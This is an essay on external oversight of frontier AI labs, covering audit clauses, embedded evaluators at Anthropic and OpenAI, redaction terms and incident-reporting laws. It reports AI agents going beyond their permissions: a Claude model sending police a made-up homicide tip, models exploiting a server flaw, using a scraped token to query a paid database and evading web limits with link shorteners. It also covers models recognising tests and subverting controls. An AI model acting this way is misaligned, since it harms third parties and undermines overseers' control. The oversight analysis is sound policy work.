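METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example to copy. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose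 was "<50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic followed up with five employees who at first gave a less reassuring answer, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't.

METR also listed the public evidence and private documents it had seen, including Anthropic's internal review and the survey questions, which were private. It noted that it had received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and that it hadn't judged whether Anthropic was right to keep the private evidence private. An appendix gave the dates of the work, from 6 March to 27 April.

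METR wrote that Anthropic had reviewed the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement and had removed nothing. It also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and said it wanted to end such vetoes. The veto is a serious weakness, because a company that can block bad reviews can make its record look better than it is. But Anthropic had at least let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

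METR published two versions. The updated one left out the complaint about the miscounted answer because Anthropic was expected to correct its report, but METR kept the original online and recommended that readers use it. Other auditors should do the same, because a company shouldn't be able to erase the record of an error by fixing it after an auditor points it out.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

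Publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 outside reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of them to be significant risks and looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found none for 154, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

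Companies surely fixed some of the 154 quietly, as they often do with security problems, so the share of warnings they ignored is lower than 86%. A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. But an outsider can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, which is a good argument for making the response part of the contract. The company should have to answer each finding by a fixed date, and the auditor should return to check that the repair works. In Gujarat, the plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on more honest reports. Where there is no regulator, a deadline and a second visit are a modest substitute.

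### Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks independent audits may be premature for one important danger: people losing control of powerful AI systems. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled way to measure this risk. Companies report scores on tests of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended), but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. AI might also begin to improve itself so quickly that an estimate of the risk is out of date within months. Companies' claims about the risk are too general to verify or disprove, so an auditor has little to check.

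She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, accept that there are no settled criteria and suggest that experts develop them for new risks. But much of what bears on loss of control is ordinary conduct that anyone with access can check. An auditor can find out whether a person reviewed the changes that AI agents made to the training code, and whether the monitoring system could stop an agent or only keep a record. Neither check requires knowing how to measure a model's hidden intentions. METR's review also shows that an outsider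 can judge whether a company's evidence supports its claim, even where there is no agreed measure of the risk. METR has begun publishing its methods in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, including one for analysing whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm.

Brundage and colleagues expect many details to stay confidential, so the public would rely on the auditor's judgement, but Cotra wants readers to see enough evidence to judge for themselves. Her standard is better where the evidence can safely be published, because confidentiality can conceal an auditor's failings as easily as a company's.

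She seems right that no auditor should currently certify that a company's loss-of-control risk is low, because auditors lack the science to support that conclusion. She still calls checking safety policies a valuable role for auditors. An auditor can avoid her objection by reporting which controls existed, whether they worked during the audit and what remains unknown, without giving an overall verdict.

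### One audit clause, drafted badly and then well

Suppose that the developer of Heron promised in its framework that a human expert would review every change its AI agents made to training code. On 8 February 2027, a team lead switched the review off and marked the change as minor. Its lawyers propose this clause:

> The Company will engage an independent auditor to assess periodically whether the safety controls for Heron are appropriate and operating as intended, and will share the results with stakeholders as appropriate.

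An auditor could honestly give Heron a clean report under this clause, because the team lead intended to switch the review off and it stayed off. The company could also choose the auditor, limit the audit to the public version of Heron, postpone it until next year and treat its chief executive as the only appropriate stakeholder.

A better clause is longer:

> The auditor will determine whether a qualified employee reviewed every change that Heron agents made to training code between 11 January and 12 April 2027, before the change took effect. One unreviewed change is a failure. The auditor will apply the attached safety framework, as in force on 11 January, and disregard later amendments. The audit covers every version of Heron, including those used only inside the Company. The auditor may widen the scope and will report any objection by the Company. The Company will provide the complete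 code history, access logs and change tickets, and will let the auditor interview staff without their managers. The auditor will work at AAL-2 or higher, and will treat a review as not done if the Company withholds its record. The independent directors will draw the auditor by lot from at least four qualified firms that own no shares in the Company and sell it no other services, and will pay a fixed fee in advance from a separate account. A second firm, drawn the same way, will repeat a random 20% of the checks without notice. By 30 June the auditor will send the full report to the independent directors and publish a signed summary stating the scope, the assurance level, the conclusion, any access refused, and the number of redactions with the reason for each. The Company may correct factual errors and remove security details, but it may not change the conclusion or block publication. Within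 30 days the Company will publish what it will do about each finding, who is responsible and by when. The auditor will check the repairs 90 days later and publish the result. The conclusion lapses if the Company changes what Heron agents may do without human review.

Calling a change "minor" does not protect the company under this clause, because the auditor compares the whole code history with the record of reviews. The first unreviewed change after 8 February counts as a failure, and the public learns of it by 30 June.

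## Placing outside evaluators inside a company: access, redaction and publication

Under that clause, Heron's unreviewed changes would become known by the end of June. The main attraction of an embedded assessment is that it can find such problems sooner. An outsider working inside the company with access to its permission records could have found these changes in February.

METR first placed an evaluator inside a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff members spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host larger teams, but on very different terms.

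### What an assessor can learn on site

A remote tester usually gets to use a model over the internet shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing can miss risks. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before there is a final model to test. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo had an interest in the paper's conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but METR's three weeks at Anthropic support the conclusion. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring, and thought some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

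An assessor on site can also watch a model change during training. Bad behaviour can appear partway through and leave no visible trace in the finished model, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They cite OpenAI's o3, whose rate of saying that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training. Someone who tested only the released version wouldn't know that training had caused the increase.

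Engineers also know a lot that they never write down, including where they think the safety systems are weak. An assessor who interviews them and sits in on meetings can compare the written procedure with what people actually do. But employees may speak less freely around the assessor, or move awkward discussions to a channel the assessor can't see.

Companies worry that an on-site assessor may overhear and leak things unrelated to the assessment. But remote testing has security risks too, because the company has to open its models to an outside network. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. On site, the company can supply the laptop, log what the assessor opens and check what leaves the building.

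### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues divide the design into seven questions and make a recommendation on each.

1. Subject. They would start with three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models stay aligned throughout training and use. The second area would have covered Heron, because assessors would read the records of who requested and approved each new permission. As far as the authors knew, nobody had yet tried an assessment of that kind.

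2. Information. Assessors should get the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A company that refuses a request should have a specific reason and tell the assessor what it is. Assessors need all three sources because they can check one against another. A policy might require a person to read every alert, an engineer might admit that people skip most of them, and the log would show how many.

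3. Duration. The recommendation is continuous access. A fixed period is easier to plan, but it can end before the assessors have followed up what they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, needed six days on site instead of two to investigate an incident at OpenAI. Continuous access has its own danger, which is that assessors start to think like the people they sit beside. Charnock and colleagues suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the findings.

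4. Timing. Serious incidents and material changes should lead to targeted investigations. If a company can't yet host a permanent team, it should hold regular reviews, with extra ones after such events. Reviews at the company's discretion are the weakest option, because it may invite outsiders only when it expects good news. A trigger based on "material" changes has a similar problem, since Heron's team lead had marked the crucial change as minor. A permanent team can decide for itself what looks important.

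5. Terms. The two sides should agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before the work starts. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a company withdraw before the assessors publish. This would amount to a veto, so assessors should refuse such a clause, or at least keep the right to announce that the company had used it.

6. Disclosure. Assessors should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including their evidence, their doubts and any recommendation that the company hasn't acted on. The company would see the report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The assessors would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

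7. Escalation. The company should make a senior employee formally accountable for responding, and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues want a government body to receive the worst cases too, but only as the practice matures. Until then, an assessor whom the board ignores has nobody else to turn to except the public, and the company can redact what the public sees.

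These are demanding recommendations, and neither company has yet agreed to all of them publicly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

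Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the information and share their evidence and conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower publishing rights.

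OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It covers four organisations, each with a separate scope. The table below draws on the evaluators' statements and the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Agreement | Team and length | Subject and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Employee-like access, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR publishes its risk assessments. Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
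| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two public reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access | METR publishes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
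| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | One public report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models. The board's safety committee gets the full version |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

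Goodfire's work is useful, but it isn't much of an outside check, since its main audience is the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a future sale gives Goodfire a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

OpenAI's new terms are still a clear improvement on its old ones. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the contract's terms as confidential. A tester who found those terms unreasonable might not have been free to disclose them. The evaluators can now publish their main terms and explain how these limit the work.

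Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest statement of terms for placing outside evaluators inside a company. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model and the raw text of the models' reasoning. They can request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

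The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms. Outsiders know least about those models, and examining them is one of the main reasons to put assessors inside a company. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on an internal one, it can tell the committee about both results but publish only the first, so the eventual report could make the tests look more reliable than they are.

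Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a decent reason for this, since employees can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to take back. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm its own failings. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule would do little harm if Apollo could check the relevant log, so its effect depends on how many records OpenAI lets it see.

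### How much a redaction can remove

Anthropic presented its right to redact the embedded team's reports as narrow. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

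Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable aim for safety as well as for business, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a less careful competitor do the same. But METR was assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so much of the useful evidence was bound to count as such information. Depending on a report's subject, even a narrowly worded redaction right can cover most of it.

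METR handled Anthropic's redactions well. It disclosed them, described every one that mattered to its conclusions, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra's argument that outsiders should see the evidence themselves is strongest in a case like this.

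Better contract terms could reduce the damage. They should list the permitted reasons for a redaction and let someone other than the company settle disputes. An unredacted copy should go to a body that can act on it, as Transluce's will. Redactions should also expire, because a trade secret about AI research may be worth little after a year.

Publication delays also need a limit. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers similarly allow time to fix software flaws, often about 90 days, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. But publishing a finding that the company skipped a promised review doesn't help attackers, so the assessor should be free to do it immediately.

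### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That will discourage the employees with the most to report, especially since researchers have already lost their jobs over contact with METR.

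OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The access may well be deep, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says in its announcement that its access in the pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he also concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. The accord is much easier to meet because it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't mention employee-like access.

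Apollo's own announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), set four questions for the pilot:

- Does training give models an incentive to subvert controls?
- Can tests provoke subversion?
- Does it happen during internal use?
- Would the relevant reasoning be detectable?

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

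Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during the talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

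Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, so they may disagree about whether OpenAI meant to offer more later. If Meinke is right, Apollo could answer only part of its first question and very little of the other three. In November, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The plural supports Apollo's account, but "selected" meant that OpenAI could choose which ones to share. A schedule listing each model and record, and when access to it would begin, would have prevented most of this argument.

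Apollo had also said earlier that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, presumably hoping for more access later. That is a reasonable gamble for a pilot, but it left Apollo with little leverage except publicity. Apollo was at least able to make the disagreement public, whereas under the 2025 contract terms outsiders might never have heard about it.

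### How bank examiners compare

In his September pledge, Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing mainly that METR isn't independent because it has close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. SE Gyges's lesser objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.

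Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks at Anthropic, though the arrangements look superficially alike. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, as Charnock and colleagues note. A bank can't turn them away. Federal law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the OCC can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. If Anthropic refuses METR a document, METR can complain in public but can't force Anthropic to hand it over. SE Gyges is right that METR's position depends on Anthropic's consent, but overstates the contrast by saying that bank regulators send people to prison, which is up to prosecutors and courts.

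METR has one advantage over US bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, subject to redactions. Bank examination reports are confidential, and the public usually learns of a problem only when the regulator takes formal action.

Legal powers haven't always kept examiners independent, either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to banks and to superiors. In 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank. She said she was fired for refusing to change a negative finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

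Wells Fargo is a more worrying example because the examiners there had the information they needed. The OCC had staff on site while the bank's employees were opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The OCC's own 2017 review found that examiners had known in 2010 about some 700 whistleblower complaints and hadn't followed them up properly. Cases like these can't show how common capture is, but they show that deep access and strong legal powers aren't enough if the people on site stop asking questions. An embedded team at an AI company doesn't have those legal powers, so it probably needs even more supervision from people who aren't on site.

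### Money, staff and later jobs

METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier developers' employees. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. SE Gyges fairly objects that tokens are worth money, although METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for some of its tokens. Transluce similarly receives free computing from OpenAI but no payment.

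SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The suggestion that everyone involved tacitly intended the money to go to METR is speculation, as SE Gyges more or less admits. The personal connections are harder to dismiss, because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

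METR doesn't charge Anthropic, so changing who pays, which seems to have helped a lot in Gujarat, wouldn't solve this. A second team from an unconnected organisation could check a sample of METR's work, but it would need the same access as METR, and Anthropic currently gives its other evaluators less.

The company may also influence who the assessors are. OpenAI must approve each Transluce assessor and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. People who will see valuable secrets need some screening. Transluce could guard against abuse by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of these grounds.

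There are also very few assessors. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges, who doubts that they could even record what a company with thousands of staff is doing. Six METR employees can't watch everything at Anthropic, but they don't need to if they can choose what to inspect without warning. A bigger problem is that METR also works at OpenAI and reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so few qualified people would be left to replace it if either relationship went wrong. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

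Cooling-off periods restrict where assessors can work after an assessment. Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss them as a way to stop assessors from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor. US bank supervision has a similar restriction: for a year after leaving, certain senior examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised. That rule also addresses the danger to the public that an examiner will go easy on a future employer. An AI contract that bars assessors only from joining competitors would protect the company without reducing this danger. It could even increase the danger by making the company the most attractive employer still open to them. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a board or journalist should check that the restriction applies to jobs at OpenAI as well as at its competitors.

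## Reporting incidents: what counts, who is told and how fast

Most developers don't host an embedded team, but a reporting rule can require any of them to tell an outsider when something has gone wrong. This works only if the company notices the problem and it meets the rule's definition of an incident.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out, and one of those pages was a police request for information about the case. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive,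 but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days later the company described the case publicly. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and that their officials met with Anthropic.

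AFP, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), wrote that authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic actually told the police 81 days after Claude sent the tip. It didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, then took nine more to report it. A reporting deadline can shorten the nine days, but it won't shorten the 72 unless it also gives the company a reason to look for such incidents.

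### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

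A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Only the last of the four covers a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. That threshold seems too high, since the state would want to know about the theft before the thief used the model.

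New York's RAISE Act originally defined incidents more broadly. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered events such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of its controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments brought the definition close to California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured.

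A narrow definition keeps trivial reports from overwhelming a small office. It is also fairly easy to apply, since a company can tell whether somebody has died. But it gives the regulator little warning, because most of these events become reportable only after the harm has happened.

### The current deadlines

The table compares the three laws with a demand that the White House's Super Intelligence Force made after Anthropic's disclosure. The California deadlines come from CounselStack's copy of the statute. Kwon and Casper give New York's 72-hour deadline, which the March amendments kept. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full text of the White House demand.

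| Rule | What to report | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | When the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same incidents as California | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | The responsible state office |
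| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| White House demand, 9 October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | Not stated | The affected organisations and the public, and presumably the task force |

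"Systemic risk" is the EU's label for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code's deadlines in days bind only companies that have signed it. Others, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must report "without undue delay".

The White House demand is the broadest of the four and the least clear. The task force said notification was "not optional", but as Curi and colleagues point out, it didn't explain how it would enforce this or what the penalty would be. It also didn't define an incident, so a company that took the demand literally would have to report every wrong answer from a chatbot.

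California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), but the incident reports may contain very little. The statute requires the reporting form to include four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of it, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the date the company discovered the incident, so the state could be unable to tell whether a report met the 15-day deadline. The Office of Emergency Services should add that date to the form, which it can do without a new law.

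A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code is stricter and calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California's office must review what developers send, but the section doesn't require it to investigate. A proposed federal AI Safety Board might do that.

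The public can't request California's incident reports under the state's public records law. Instead, the California Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If only two or three incidents qualified, readers might learn little from the summary.

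### The Philadelphia tip under each rule

The tip wasn't a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived the police, not Anthropic. The reporting duty also applies only to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Haiku may be too small. For smaller models, the law only "encourages" developers to report incidents. Even if the tip had counted, the 15-day reporting period would have run from 28 September to 13 October.

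New York's law wasn't in force yet. If it had been, and the tip had qualified, the deadline would have been 1 October. Anthropic took nine days to report to the police, and a developer that took that long to report under the law would have missed the deadline.

In the EU, the tip would not meet the test of serious harm, and the same uncertainty about Haiku's size applies. A similar tip in Lyon that named an innocent man might meet it, since it could breach his data protection rights. The developer would then probably have 15 days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

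The tip clearly falls within the White House demand. Nine days is hard to call immediate, but the White House made the demand two days after Anthropic told the police.

So Anthropic probably broke no reporting deadline. California counts its deadline from discovery, so Anthropic would not have broken it even if the tip had stayed unnoticed in its logs for a year. An analysis for the California Legislature instead described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which would have put it at 2 August, eight weeks before Anthropic knew of the incident.

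A reporting deadline that runs from the incident would discourage companies from searching their old logs, though, because they would already have missed the deadline for any old incident they found. A deadline that runs from discovery avoids this, but it rewards companies for not monitoring. Regulators could solve both problems by also requiring companies to review their logs. Suppose developers had 14 days to review the logs of any agent with live internet access, and then 15 days to report. Anthropic would have had to find the tip by 1 August and report it by 16 August, 52 days before it actually told the police. A company that did its reviews properly but still missed something could report it later without a penalty.

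New York's 2025 bill also had a useful answer to the smaller problem of companies taking their time to decide whether an incident has occurred. The reporting deadline started to run as soon as the developer knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that one had.

The incident rules in the three laws don't require developers to tell the people affected, except where an urgent report happens to go to them. The White House demand is better on this point. A company could send the affected organisation a short notice within a day or two and the full analysis later. The police, for example, probably wouldn't have needed nine days of analysis to delete a false tip.

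### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's public account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on 9 October and went well beyond what any of the three laws would have required. It describes four kinds of behaviour: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction or fee to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on web access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying.

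According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built a tool to detect and block such behaviour. It said the tool blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tool would block new cases, because Anthropic built it with these ones in mind.

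Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so some of the most important facts came from other sources. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" looks fair on this evidence, but readers needed the State Department's account to check it.

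### Learning from near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the total has passed two million. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the FAA and others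 to urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database.

Reporting also protects the person who does it. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

AI developers have similar near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real companies or organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so any other developer using that partner would want to know, just as TWA's pilots would have wanted to know about United's near miss. An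 engineer who notices such a mistake may keep quiet for the same reason as a pilot who descended too early.

A similar system for AI would need reports to go to a body that doesn't punish people. California only partly separates receiving reports from enforcement. Its Attorney General brings the lawsuits and its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but either may pass reports to other agencies, and the law's reporting section offers no protection in exchange for voluntary reports. Anonymity would also be harder than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are so few frontier developers that people in the industry could often guess which one a report was about.

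The protection should cover individuals who make honest mistakes, not the company. Otherwise a company could skip an expensive safeguard, report the resulting incident and escape the fine.

### Crash reports and what Cruise left out

Confidential reporting works for near misses, but reporting serious harm should be mandatory. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance. At first, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and send an update after ten days. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025.

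The best part of this rule is its trigger, which requires a company to report a qualifying crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company must report even if it believes the system wasn't to blame, or if the software switched itself off a second before the crash. An AI rule could copy this by requiring a report whenever an agent submits a form, sends a message or runs code on an outsider's system without permission. Such a rule would have covered the Philadelphia tip without anyone having to decide whether it was "critical".

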